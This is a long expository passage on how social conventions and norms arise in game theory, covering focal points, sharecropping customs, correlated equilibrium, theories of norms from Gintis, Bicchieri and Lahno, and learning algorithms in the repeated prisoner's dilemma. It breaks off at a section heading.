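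Glenn Ellison showed in 1993 that selection is much faster when people deal only with their neighbours. In a circle of villagers, for example, each person might trade only with the two beside them. If two neighbours switch to gold by mistake, each has one partner who uses gold, and so does the person just beyond each of them. Gold is worthwhile if half of a person's partners use it, so it spreads around the circle two people at a time. A pair who switched to notes by mistake would switch back. In a larger circle, the first pair tends to switch to gold sooner because more pairs might do so, but gold has further to spread.

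Small groups can form a first convention quickly. *The Evolution of Social Norms* (Young 2015) describes an experiment by Gallo in which groups of six buyers bargained with a computerized seller over 17 units. In each round, buyer and seller both named a demand, and each got what they asked for if the two demands added up to no more than 17. Buyers saw samples of what the seller had recently demanded from their neighbours. In 11 of 13 trials, at least five of the six buyers settled on the same demand, after 33 rounds on average, but that demand ranged from 9 to 14 across groups. What buyers could see also affected their demands, which were about 10% higher in a well-connected network than in one where most buyers had a single neighbour.

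Real societies can change conventions deliberately instead of waiting for accidents to coincide. Foot binding lasted for centuries in China because families feared that daughters with natural feet wouldn't find good husbands. Official bans repeatedly failed. The practice disappeared almost entirely within a generation after reformers persuaded groups of families to pledge together not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. In Gerry Mackie's account, which Young summarizes, the pledges worked because they changed many families' expectations at once.

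### Driving sides

Young (1996), in *The Economics of Convention*, asks readers to imagine drivers who have to get out and negotiate whenever two vehicles approach each other. Any rule is better than that, and left and right work equally well. Drivers on the same road have to follow the same rule, but the physical situation doesn't determine which one.

Historical events determined which side of the road people drive on, though these were not always small accidents. According to Piatecki's *Pourquoi conduit-on à droite*, keeping left was the original norm and had physiological advantages, and some people attribute the change to French revolutionaries who wanted to break with old customs. If so, politics outweighed a slight natural advantage to keeping left.

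Contact between countries reduces the variety of conventions. Sweden drove on the left until 1967, when its government moved all traffic to the right, as in the neighbouring countries. An island has less reason to match other countries. A mismatch can last a long time if it causes trouble only at the border. New South Wales and Victoria kept different railway gauges well into the twentieth century, and trains between Sydney and Melbourne needed a mechanical switch.

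### Crop shares

Under a sharecropping contract, the tenant keeps a fixed fraction of each harvest and the landowner takes the rest. Landowners and tenants want different fractions, so sharecropping is a harder test for the theory than the choice of driving side. Both still lose if they can't agree, and a customary share lets them settle on a fraction without having to bargain over it.

Young's article uses survey data from more than 300 Indian villages. Almost everyone within a village used the same crop-sharing terms, but terms differed between villages, even those with similar soil, rainfall and sizes of landholding. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) uses the case to distinguish the effects of the environment from those of norms. Where harvests can fail, sharing the crop spreads the risk, which helps explain why such contracts are common, but the risk doesn't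 determine the shares. The paper's test for a norm is to run a system many times under similar conditions and see whether it settles on different outcomes. The villages approximate such a set of runs.

*The Terms of Agricultural Contracts* (Burke and Young, 2000) uses more detailed data on 935 farms in Illinois. If landowners and tenants bargained separately over each farm, the tenant's share should fall as the soil improves. For example, if two farms need the same work but one grows a crop worth $400 an acre and the other $800, a tenant who would accept half of the first crop would, ignoring other costs, accept a quarter of the second. Yet in northern Illinois about 95% of contracts divided the corn equally, although some soils were rated nearly twice as productive as others. In the south only 14% did so, and most of the rest gave the tenant three fifths or two thirds.

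Soil explains part of the difference between the regions. The line between them roughly follows the southern edge of the last major glaciation, and southern soil is poorer on average, so tenants there need a larger share to earn a living. Young's later model of the Illinois data predicts that each region's custom will reflect its average soil. If Illinois farmers started over, southern tenants would probably end up with the larger share again.

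Soil quality doesn't explain the difference in contracts between north and south. On land of the same medium quality, tenants received half the crop in the north and usually three fifths or two thirds in the south. Northern farm wages were about 5% higher, which should have given northern tenants the larger share. Burke and Young also checked whether tenants on better land earned more because they were better farmers or bore more risk. Yields on good soil were no higher than the soil alone would predict, and they varied less from year to year.

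Unmeasured differences could still explain some of the uniformity. Douglas Allen and Dean Lueck argued in 2009 that a narrow range of shares may be the best way to stop tenants from skimping on several inputs at once. That might explain why contracts vary so little within a region, but it doesn't easily explain why farms with the same soil follow different rules on either side of the line. The Indian villages are better evidence of historical accident, because many villages that use different shares don't differ in soil or rainfall.

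## Schelling's meeting problem and focal points

People who face a problem for the first time have no convention to follow, as drivers and tenant farmers do, but they often coordinate anyway. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling published people's answers to a puzzle of this kind. Two people have to meet in New York City on a certain day. They haven't agreed on a place or time, they can't communicate, and each knows that the other has the same instructions. More than half the respondents chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon.

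Schelling was teaching at Yale, in Connecticut, and many of the respondents were students. In a 2005 interview with the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, he explained that most male and female students in New England then attended single-sex colleges. Couples therefore met in New York, where their trains arrived at Grand Central. Later students almost never chose Grand Central.

Schelling called such answers focal points. A focal point is an option that people choose because it stands out to them and they expect it to stand out to others. The table shows other puzzles from the same informal survey, in which respondents tried to give the same answer as a partner.

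| Task | Most common answer | How many gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Name heads or tails | Heads | 36 of 42 |
| Mark one square in a four-by-four grid | Upper left | 24 of 41 |
| Write a positive number | 1 | Two fifths |
| Name an amount of money | $1,000,000 | 12 of 41 |
| Divide $100 between piles A and B | $50 in each | 36 of 41 |

### What standard theory leaves out

Game theory normally describes a game by its players, their possible strategies and the payoffs. The names of the strategies don't matter. If a thousand meeting places are equally convenient, meeting at any of them is an equilibrium, and the theory gives no reason to prefer Grand Central to a bench in Queens. Two people who chose at random would meet, on average, once in a thousand tries.

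Adding labels to the theory is harder than it sounds. Janssen's *Focal Points* (1997) describes an early attempt by the philosopher David Gauthier. Two people want to meet at one of two London stations, St Pancras or Marylebone. One is coming from Leicester, and St Pancras stands out because more trains from Leicester go there. Gauthier argued that each person's real choice is whether to seek the station that stands out or to ignore the clue and toss a coin. If both seek it, they are sure to meet. Otherwise they meet half the time, so he concluded that seeking it is the only sensible choice.

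Margaret Gilbert pointed out that Gauthier had omitted a third option, which is to go to the station that does *not* stand out. If both people do that, they are also sure to meet, so there are again two equilibria with equal payoffs.

Precedent has the same problem. Suppose the two met at St Pancras yesterday and the only other station is Marylebone. They can meet today by both returning or by both switching, and logic alone can't explain why they would return. If there were a third station, returning would be the only rule sure to work, because people who switch would still have to choose between the other two.

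### First instincts or a rule for everyone

Level-*k* reasoning is one explanation of how people find focal points. A level-0 player chooses whatever first comes to mind. A level-1 player expects others to do this and chooses the option most likely to match them. A level-2 player expects others to be at level 1, and so on. When players only want to match, each higher level copies the one below, so everyone above level 0 chooses the option they believe comes to mind first for the most people.

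The other explanation is team reasoning, which Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what the other person will do?" The team reasoner looks for the rule that would work best if both players followed it, and then follows it.

Level-k reasoning and team reasoning can lead to different choices. If the options are three seaside resorts and an inland town, and most people would rather visit a resort, a level-1 player tries to guess which resort is the favourite. A team reasoner may notice that people's guesses will differ, and choose the inland town because it is the only one of its kind.

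In Bacharach's version of the idea, players may notice different things. In an example Janssen describes, two players win a prize if they choose the same wooden block out of ten. Two blocks are yellow and eight are red, and one of the red blocks has a wavy grain that is easy to miss. Everyone sees the colours, and a player who notices the grain thinks there is a probability *v* that the other has noticed it too. Players who see only the colours choose a yellow block, because there are fewer of them, and match each other half the time.

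A player who notices the grain succeeds with probability *v* if everyone who notices it chooses the wavy block, and with probability 1/2 if they choose a yellow block like the other players. The wavy block is therefore the better choice only when *v* is above 1/2, so a good focal point has to be obvious as well as rare.

Janssen warns that researchers can use this theory to justify almost any choice unless they separately measure how likely people are to notice each feature. Level-*k* theory has a similar weakness because it depends on an assumption about what comes to mind first. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues showed in 2014 that no single assumption about level-0 players could explain how people behaved with the same set of labels in coordination games, hide-and-seek, and games where both players want to differ.

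### Experiments on how people reason

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, asked one group open-ended questions and accepted any answer. They asked a second group the same questions but rewarded its members for matching a partner. When asked to name a day of the year, about 6% of the first group and 44% of the second wrote 25 December. Janssen reports that two randomly chosen members of the second group gave the same answer with probability 0.80 when naming a car manufacturer, 0.79 for a mountain and 0.51 for a year. The first group matched much less often.

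People who want to coordinate therefore do more than write down the first thing they think of, but level-k theory and team reasoning both predict this. A level-1 player might choose Christmas because it is the day others are most likely to think of first, and a team reasoner might choose it because it is the most distinctive day.

In *Explaining Focal Points*, Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) tested the two theories against each other by adding a third group. Some people picked any option they liked, some guessed what the pickers had chosen, and some tried to match each other. If matching depends on beliefs about first instincts, the matchers should choose roughly what the guessers guessed. Team reasoners might instead choose something that few people would pick or guess, like the inland town. One of the two experiments strongly supported team reasoning, while the other supported cognitive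 hierarchy theory, a close relative of level-*k*. Bardsley and colleagues concluded from questionnaires that how people reason depends on the context.

Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, studied when people reason as a team, using games with three equilibria, two of which players couldn't tell apart. If matching on either of these two pays each player 10, for example, and matching on the third pays 9, players who go for 10 match only half the time and earn 5 on average. The best rule for the pair is therefore to choose the 9. But a level-1 player, who expects the other player to choose at random among all three, chooses one of the 10s. Faillo and colleagues found that people were less likely to reason as a team in games like this, where the best joint rule leads to an outcome that is worse for both players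 than either of the others. They were more likely to do so when that outcome gave the players more equal payoffs than the alternatives.

How people reason affects how much focal points can vary. First instincts come largely from upbringing and recent experience, so people who rely on them should settle on different focal points in different places. Team reasoners can use more abstract features, such as an option being the only one of its kind, but they still have to notice the same features.

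### When matching favours one player

Most norms of cooperation benefit some people more than others, and even a small conflict of interest can make a focal point much less effective. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) asked University of Chicago students to imagine that they and another student each had to choose between the Sears Tower, the city's most famous skyscraper, and the AT&T Building. When matching on either building paid both players $100, 90% chose the Sears Tower, so random pairs would match 82% of the time. In another version, matching on one building paid the second player slightly more than the first, and matching on the other did the reverse. Only about 60% then chose the Sears Tower, and the expected rate of matching fell to 52%, close to the 50% expected if both players tossed coins.

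In a game with options called X and Y, pairs would match 64% of the time when matching paid both players $5, but only 38% when it paid one $5 and the other $5.10. With the $5.10 payoff, most people chose the option that favoured their partner, so pairs often failed to match. When the larger payoff was $6 or $10, most people chose the option that favoured themselves, and the match rate rose only to about 46%. Crawford and colleagues suggest a level-*k* explanation, in which people give way if they expect their partner to be greedy and hold out if they expect their partner to give way.

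Schelling had been more optimistic about people's willingness to accept the smaller share, but his data also show less matching when players' interests conflict. When heads paid one player $3 and the other $2, and tails did the reverse, 31 of 44 people still chose heads. Random pairs would match about 58% of the time, compared with 76% when the players had no conflict of interest.

People can coordinate on a strong enough focal point even when their interests conflict. In another of Schelling's puzzles, three players called A, B and C each had to write the three letters in some order. If all three orders matched, the player whose letter came first won $3, the second $2 and the third $1. At least three quarters of the people in each role wrote ABC, including 14 of the 16 in C's role, who would win the least from that order. A random trio with one person from each role would agree more than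 half the time, compared with one time in 36 if each person picked an order at random.

These results make it harder to see how two strangers could settle on an unequal norm. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, patient players can sustain average payoffs of 4 and 1.5, or the reverse. A faint clue about who should get the 4 is unlikely to be enough, so they would probably need a stronger one, such as precedent or an established difference in rank. Under the equal norm of 3 each, they don't have to decide who gets more. However, the skyscraper and X–Y games gave people only one attempt. People who meet repeatedly might reach an unequal arrangement by accident and then keep it because it works.

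Equal outcomes also attract people for reasons unrelated to coordination. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* points out that people may choose an equal split because they like equality, but are much less likely to choose an option because they like its label. The literature review in *Compromise or Alternation?* (2026) reports that people facing unequal payoffs tend to favour fairer outcomes even when these are less efficient.

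### Landmarks, numbers and precedents

Some focal points obviously depend on local knowledge. Grand Central lost its advantage among American students within a few decades, and 25 December stands out only to people who know about Christmas. Other answers depend on culture less obviously. When naming an amount of money, all but three of Schelling's 41 respondents chose a power of ten, which would have no special appeal to people who counted in twelves. The preference for the upper-left square may come from reading left to right and top to bottom.

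The number 1 is a better candidate for a universal focal point. Janssen notes that people who are just asked to name any number give a wide variety of answers. Several numbers could plausibly be everybody's favourite, but there is only one smallest positive whole number, and it is the same in every system of counting. Even so, three fifths of Schelling's respondents wrote something else.

Uniqueness also matters when people choose a meeting place on a map. When Schelling gave people a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven who went to the house all met, and the four who went to crossroads all chose different ones. On a map with many houses and one crossroads, most people went to the crossroads. But what seems unique depends on what people know. Schelling expected ordinary people lost on a circular plain to head for its centre, but he expected only mathematicians to think of the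 centre of gravity of an irregular area.

Precedent may be the most widely available clue, since anyone who remembers what worked last time can repeat it. But it would not make separate groups converge on the same norm. Two groups that follow precedent will each keep doing whatever they happened to do first, as the Indian villages did with their different crop shares.

### Equal and unequal choices in different cultures

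In *Culture-dependent strategies in coordination games* (2014), Matthew Jackson and Yiqing Xing tested whether people in different countries find the same outcome focal. More than a thousand people, mostly in India and the United States, played a coordination game online in pairs. According to *Culture influences strategy in online coordination game* (2014), a press release about the research, the players could match on 30 cents each or on either of two splits that gave one player 20 cents and the other 50, and both got nothing if they failed to match.

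The equal outcome pays 60 cents in total and the unequal ones pay 70. Most players chose the equal outcome, but players in India chose an unequal one significantly more often than Americans did, sometimes even when it gave them the smaller share. The Indian players also responded more strongly when the experimenters prompted unequal play.

The players' expectations suggest that this was more than a difference in taste. People predicted their compatriots' choices better than foreigners' choices. They also matched more often, and earned more, when they played with someone from their own population. In the press release, Jackson says that players projected their own culture onto the other. The comparison is imperfect because 50 cents buys more in India than in the United States, but the failures to match between groups are hard to explain if the same outcome stood out equally to everyone.

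Even an equilibrium that is better for everyone is not a reliable focal point. Brookings' *Learning to cooperate and a culture of honor* describes an experiment with 122 high- and low-caste men in ten villages in Uttar Pradesh, India. By the tenth round, 80% of the low-caste pairs were cooperating, compared with fewer than half of the high-caste pairs. Earlier studies, all with American students, had found that pairs who play repeatedly almost always reach the efficient equilibrium. The researchers suggest that cultures differ in whether people take a loss caused by a partner's move as an insult.

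Who the players are can also affect how they play, and the effect varies between countries. Adriani and Pompeo (2021) found that less educated participants in India played more aggressively against women, while highly educated men in Norway played more aggressively against men. Because these effects appeared only in particular groups, they are weaker evidence than the overall difference that Jackson and Xing found. *Collectivism-individualism* (2020) reports that players from a more collectivist background coordinated better, but cautions that this might be partly due to its choice of games.

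### Equal shares of what?

Equal division is the strongest candidate for a universal focal point among cooperative norms. Schelling asked pairs of people to each claim a share of $100 without communicating, and both would get nothing if their claims added up to more than $100. Of the 40 people asked, 36 claimed $50. But equal division was no longer the focal point when Schelling described a problem of the same form differently.

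| Description | Usual answer | How many gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Two people divide $100 | $50 each | 36 of 40 |
| People with incomes of $100 and $150 share a tax of $25 | $10 and $15 | 12 of 16 |
| The same tax, with details of family size, spending and so on | $12.50 each | Most |
| An owner and a finder divide $16 of lost money after a mediator suggests $11 and $5 | $11 and $5 | 15 of 15 |

In the tax problem, each person has to pay the full $25 if they fail to agree, so they are in effect dividing a refund of $25. Mentioning their incomes shifted most people from equal amounts to equal proportions of income. They could also have argued that the richer person should pay a higher rate, but no single higher rate stands out. When Schelling added more facts, income was no longer the obvious basis for comparison, and people returned to equal amounts. These changes are large, although the samples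 are tiny.

Later experiments show the same ambiguity. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *How does inequality affect cooperation and coordination?* describes a game in which pairs of students had to contribute enough together to reach a target. Pairs who started with equal amounts of money quickly settled on equal contributions. Pairs with unequal amounts took longer and sometimes missed the target. Some students may have thought it fair to contribute equal amounts, and others equal proportions of what they had.

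Equality is also ambiguous over time. Suppose two players can choose between two outcomes in each round. The first outcome gives 2 to the first player and nothing to the second, and the second gives nothing to the first player and 1 to the second. If they alternate, they have equal opportunities but unequal payoffs. To get equal payoffs, they have to choose the second outcome twice as often as the first. *Normative conflict and history dependence* discusses a game with this structure and adds a third principle, efficiency, under which they would choose the first outcome every time.

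Focal points can influence people even when they can talk to each other. Schelling observed that a negotiator who retreats from demanding 60% to 50% has an obvious place to stop, while one who retreats to 49% will seem ready to concede more. Several oil-producing countries in the Middle East moved to 50–50 royalty agreements within a few years of the Second World War. But when governments funded a relief agency in the same period, they settled on 1% of each country's national product, which meant they owed very unequal sums.

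Equal division therefore seems to be a widely shared focal point when two people with no relevant differences divide a windfall in a single currency. Even then, other outcomes are possible, as ultimatum offers in small-scale societies show. Outside such cases, people first have to agree on what to equalize, and the way the problem is described often determines what they choose. Farmers in northern Illinois divided the corn equally, although this gave tenants on good soil far more for similar work.

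## The game of chicken and norms as correlating signals

Focal points help people who want to make the same choice, but two drivers who reach a crossroads together need to make different choices, because one should go while the other waits. If their situations are identical, nothing about them determines who should go. An outside signal such as a traffic light can determine this, and some theorists think social norms in general work the same way.

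### Three cards and two drivers

The drivers' problem is a version of the game of chicken. Each driver does best by going while the other waits, but if both go, they collide.

| | Column waits | Column goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Row waits** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Row goes** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver always goes and earns 7 while the other always waits and earns 2. In the third, each driver waits with probability 2/3. Against such an opponent, waiting earns (2/3) × 6 + (1/3) × 2 and going earns (2/3) × 7. Both equal 14/3, or about 4.67, so neither driver can gain by changing strategy.

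Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, showed how a signal could give both drivers more than this. Suppose a mediator draws one of three equally likely cards, marked "both wait", "only Row goes" and "only Column goes". The mediator then privately tells each driver what to do, without revealing the card. If both obey, each averages (6 + 2 + 7)/3, or 5. Neither has a reason to disobey:

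- A driver who hears "go" knows that the other has heard "wait". Going earns 7 and waiting would earn 6.
- A driver who hears "wait" knows that the other is equally likely to have heard "wait" or "go". Waiting earns (6 + 2)/2, or 4, and going would earn (7 + 0)/2, or 3.5.

This is a correlated equilibrium, in which players base their actions on signals from a shared source and no player gains by ignoring their signal. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' signals are independent of one another.

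The scheme depends on privacy. If the mediator showed both drivers the card, each would go whenever it read "both wait", hoping for 7 instead of 6. In a game played once, a public signal can only switch the players between Nash equilibria. For example, they could toss a coin to decide who goes, but each would average only 4.5.

The mediator can raise the average to 5.25 by drawing "both wait" half the time and each of the other cards a quarter of the time. If "both wait" came up more often, a driver told to wait would go instead, confident enough that the other driver was waiting too. *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Forges and Ray, 2024) gives the general formula for this limit and traces the idea to a 1974 paper by Aumann, in which the same three-way draw gave players 5 each in a slightly larger game.

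Real players follow such recommendations only some of the time. Forges and Ray describe an experiment by Duffy and Feltovich in which people playing chicken followed about 75% of the recommendations that formed a correlated equilibrium and 53% of those that didn't. Bone and colleagues chose payoffs that made the two recommendations equally worth following, but people followed advice to give way more often than advice to go (75% against 65%).

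### Traffic lights and first possession

A traffic light works much like the mediator, since each driver sees only one side of it. *Norms as Equilibria* (Lahno 2016) considers a light with a short phase in which both directions are red, so that cars can clear the junction. A driver earns 2 by crossing while the other waits, 1 by waiting and 0 in a collision. During the all-red phase both wait, which is not a Nash equilibrium of the game without the light. But a driver who sees red can't tell whether the other light is red or green. As long as the all-red phase is no longer than one direction's green phase, a driver who goes on red has at least a one-half chance of a collision, so waiting is at least as good as going.

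Another everyday signal is who got there first. *Social norms as choreography* (Gintis, 2010) applies it to contests over territory between animals or people. Suppose the territory is worth 6 and an injury costs 10. Two aggressive contestants are equally likely to win the territory or be injured, so each averages −2. Two peaceful contestants average 3 each. When an aggressive contestant meets a peaceful one, it gets all 6, leaving the other with nothing. If contestants can't tell their roles apart, the only equilibrium in which all behave alike is for each to be aggressive with probability 0.6, and they average 1.2.

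Now suppose the first to arrive fights for the territory and the second gives way. Each contestant is first half the time and averages 3, and no one is injured. Against people who follow this rule, someone who always fought would average 2 and someone who never fought would average 1.5, so following the rule is best.

The opposite rule works equally well in this game. If newcomers fight and earlier arrivals give way, everyone again averages 3. *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks* (2018) found that this reversal of ownership as we know it usually evolved in a model where individuals could also change whom they interacted with. They became aggressive when visiting others and peaceful at home. Learners who all notice who arrived first could therefore still disagree about who should give way.

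### The choreographer and the changed payoffs

Gintis argues that a social norm is a "choreographer", a source of signals that coordinates people's moves. On an older view, which Gintis associates with David Lewis, Robert Sugden and Ken Binmore among others, a norm picks out one of a game's existing Nash equilibria. Gintis objects that a traffic light instead creates an equilibrium of a larger game that includes the signals.

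He also thinks that rational people are more likely to play correlated equilibria than Nash equilibria. Nash equilibrium makes sense if each player knows what strategies the others are using, which is a lot to assume. Aumann proved that players' choices form a correlated equilibrium under weaker assumptions, even without a mediator. The players must have a common prior, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities to everything if they had the same information. It must also be common knowledge that each maximizes expected payoff given what they know.

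As the first section explained, Cristina Bicchieri holds instead that a norm changes what people want, which can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game with two equilibria. Lahno works through one of her formulas with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. When one player breaks a norm of cooperation, both players' utilities fall by *k* times the largest loss the violation causes. A lone defection costs the victim 3 points, so with *k* = 1 the game becomes:

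| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
| **Row defects** | 2, −3 | 1, 1 |

Defecting against a cooperator now yields 2 instead of 5, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, and it is risk dominant. Cooperating is worthwhile only if a player is at least 80% sure that the other will cooperate. Greater sensitivity to the norm lowers this threshold, but the threshold stays above 50% because greater sensitivity also lowers the payoff from being exploited. Even after the norm has changed players' preferences, they need to expect each other to follow it.

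Unlike Bicchieri's norms, signals alone can't sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played once. Signals can guide drivers in chicken because each driver's best move depends on what the other does. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, defection is best whatever the other player does, so nobody has a reason to follow a recommendation to cooperate, and mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium. When the game is repeated, signals can help players choose among the many equilibria.

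*The emergence of division of labour through decentralized social sanctioning* makes a similar distinction between theories in which norms change payoffs and theories in which they select equilibria, and adds that many models combine the two. Gintis's own theory combines them when the choreographer doesn't know everything that matters to the players. In his example, police officers are supposed to report every offender they catch. Suppose an officer gains 10 from the reward for a report and usually loses 4 by filing it, but loses 13 if the offender is a friend or offers a bribe. Self-interested officers will let those offenders go. If officers also value honesty for its own sake at more than 3, they will report everyone. Gintis calls this motive a normative predisposition and argues that people evolved to have it.

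When people are otherwise indifferent, a very weak predisposition to follow a norm is enough to make them follow it. Gintis describes a chain of people who each get a chance to help someone and are then in need themselves. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by, say, 1 and raises the recipient's by 3. Each helper knows only whether the person in need helped the last time. In one equilibrium, people always help those who helped, and help the others with probability 2/3. Someone who helps therefore loses 1 and later gains 3, while someone who refuses loses nothing and later gains 2 on average. The net gain is 2 either way, so self-interest gives nobody a reason to follow the norm. The slightest wish to follow it would be enough to make people do so, but a slight wish to favour friends would be enough to make them depart from it.

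These theories are harder to combine than they look. In *Social Norms*, Grose and Paternotte (2013) compare Bicchieri's account with Binmore's, in which norms select equilibria of repeated games. Binmore treats punishment as a move in the game, such as defecting after a defection, while Bicchieri treats fear of punishment as one reason people's preferences change. But her formula lowers the victim's utility as well as the violator's, whereas fear of punishment would lower only the violator's. Grose and Paternotte also argue that neither account explains which features of a situation lead people to apply one norm rather than another.

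### How signals could acquire followers

People may come to follow a signal without anyone designing it. In Morsky and Akçay (2019), *Evolution of social norms and correlated equilibria*, a norm combines a prescription for what to do after each of several events with a description of what others will do. The events have no effect on payoffs, so believing in a norm amounts to a superstition. People are rational in that they follow a norm only if its prescription is their best choice when others act as described. They also copy the beliefs of those who are doing well.

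Such superstitions can be useful if they coordinate people. Progressive Charlestown's *How superstitions spread* (2019) gives the example of a cyclist who uses a superstition to decide whether to stop, which can benefit the cyclist if other cyclists' superstitions are correlated with it. Morsky and Akçay show that norms can emerge from random accumulations of beliefs. They also prove that a norm can be evolutionarily stable only if following it is a best response to others who follow it. Whether norms improve outcomes depends on how the events that different people observe are correlated, and some correlations make a social dilemma worse.

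Puelma Touzel (2026), in *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas*, analyses a simpler version in which each player sees a red or a green light. Players meet at random in a very large population, and prescriptions that earn more than average spread. The model compares people who wait at red and go at green, people who do the opposite, people who always go, and people who ignore the lights and play the mixed equilibrium. (It leaves out always waiting, although that is the best reply to someone who always goes.)

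One of its main examples is the game of chicken above with all payoffs halved. The table uses the original payoffs and assumes the two lights are never both green.

| How often both lights are red | Average if all wait at red | Average if all go at red | Is going at red an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 4.5 | 4.5 | Yes |
| 15% of the time | 4.7 | 3.8 | Yes |
| A third of the time | 5 | 3 | No |
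| Half the time | 5.25 | 2.25 | No |

When both lights are often red, nearly every starting population in Puelma Touzel's model ends up waiting at red. If people went at red, they would collide too often for the rule to last. When both lights are rarely red (less than a fifth of the time, with these payoffs), going at red becomes stable too, and a substantial share of starting populations end up following that rule.

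The population's starting point can therefore determine what a signal comes to mean, as it did for the predator calls in Lewis's signalling game. Here, though, one meaning can leave people worse off than having no signal. In the second row of the table, people who go at red average 3.8, less than the 4.67 they would get by ignoring the lights. No individual can do better by waiting at red, because most people who see red are facing someone who sees green and will stop.

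In Puelma Touzel's model, people could use what others did in the previous round as their correlating signal, so the signal need not come from outside the population. If those earlier moves were already well coordinated, following them would keep people coordinated.

### Which signal people follow

Correlated equilibrium allows at least as many outcomes as Nash equilibrium, because every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium. So is any lottery over Nash equilibria. In the game of chicken, a driver's average payoff in a correlated equilibrium can be anything from 2 to 7. Which equilibrium people will play then depends on which signal they follow and how they interpret it.

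Gintis regards this variety as a strength of the theory, because it allows societies to build very different ways of life on the same simple games. Lahno gives the example of a couple who want to spend their evenings together, although he prefers wrestling and she prefers the cinema. They could always do what the man prefers, go to the wrestling on weekdays and the cinema at weekends, or alternate. Each rule is stable once both expect it. This is true of the first rule even if both can see that it favours him.

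The expectations also need an explanation. Aumann defends the common prior by arguing that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls the assumption controversial. Without it, two rational drivers could each be almost certain that the other will wait, and collide. Gintis answers that a shared culture supplies the common prior, and he accepts that his analysis fails where people fundamentally disagree about how their society works. His answer is reasonable for members of one community, but it gives strangers from different communities no reason to expect the same rule.

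Lahno finds a circularity even within a community. Each person has a reason to follow the norm only if others will, and the others are in the same position. Something outside the theory has to start the process, perhaps a focal point or imitation of the kind Morsky and Akçay describe. Lahno suggests that a sense of obligation could also start it. If everyone knows that enough people will follow the rule regardless of what others do, the rest have a reason to follow it too.

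Experiments confirm that people need to share both a signal and an interpretation of it. Forges and Ray report that in a study by Duffy, Lai and Lim, more people coordinated when public recommendations named the actions directly than when they used a code with no fixed meaning. The difference was greatest among people who kept changing partners and so had less chance to settle on a meaning together. Anbarci and colleagues found in another experiment that people were less likely to follow recommendations when the resulting payoffs were more unequal.

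### Why people feel bound

Lahno's deepest objection is that selecting an equilibrium doesn't explain obligation. A driver who stops at a red light to avoid a collision is acting prudently. Someone who stops at an empty crossroads at night, with no police in sight, may do so because they believe it is right. In the standard theory, beliefs are about what other people will do, not what they ought to do. The theory also implies that people will abandon a norm as soon as they notice that they could gain by breaking it, but in practice they comply for longer.

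Bicchieri comes closer to explaining this because, in her account, people respond to what they think others expect of them. But Lahno points out that a belief that others think I have a duty is still a belief about a fact, and I can hold it without feeling any duty myself. Fear of punishment, habit, a wish to please and a sense of duty can all produce the same change in utility, so they are indistinguishable in the model. Gintis's normative predisposition is a willingness to follow norms even at some sacrifice, but Lahno considers it inconsistent with the usual assumption that people follow rules only as a means to their ends.

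Defenders of the theory can reply that it is meant to narrow down which patterns of behaviour can last, whatever people's motives, and not to describe what goes on in their minds. Lahno agrees that narrowing these down is a real contribution, and he thinks that models like Bicchieri's can make useful predictions once psychologists and sociologists have identified the motives. But a sense of obligation wouldn't necessarily make norms more alike. If people tend to feel bound by whatever rule they grew up with, everyone could feel bound while the rules differed between communities, and the feeling would make each community slower to give up its own.

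## Learning algorithms in repeated dilemmas and markets

People bring habits, expectations and a sense of duty to the games they play, whereas a learning program can start with random behaviour and adjust it only in response to payoffs. Researchers can also run the same program thousands of times, which they can't do with a society, and check whether it reaches the same outcome each time.

### Reciprocity and forgiveness

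Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, studied a population of learners who all play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with one another. Cooperating costs a player *c* and gives the partner a larger benefit *b*. Each learner's strategy consists of two probabilities. Reciprocity, *p*, is the chance of cooperating after the partner cooperates, and forgiveness, *q*, is the chance of cooperating after the partner defects. Tit-for-tat has *p* = 1 and *q* = 0, and constant defection has *p* = *q* = 0.

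The difference between the two, *r* = *p* − *q*, is a player's degree of reciprocity. It measures how much the player's behaviour depends on what the partner just did. Suppose a learner cooperates in a fraction *x* of rounds. A partner with forgiveness *q* and degree of reciprocity *r* then cooperates in a fraction *q* + *rx*, so the learner's average payoff is

*b*(*q* + *rx*) − *cx* = *bq* + (*br* − *c*)*x*.

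Each extra unit of cooperation lowers the learner's payoff by *c* and raises it by *br*, so the learner gains by cooperating more exactly when the partner's *r* is above *c*/*b*. If *b* is 1 and *c* is 1/2, the threshold is 1/2. A partner who cooperates 90% of the time after cooperation and 20% of the time after defection has an *r* of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so the learner does better by cooperating more. If the partner instead cooperates 60% of the time after defection, *r* falls to 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and the learner does better by defecting more.

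Wolfe and Plotkin's learners use gradient ascent. At each step, every learner calculates the small change in its own *p* and *q* that would most increase its average payoff against the whole population, without taking later steps into account. All the learners then make their changes at once. The learning rate determines how far a learner moves in one step.

### Why slow learners matter

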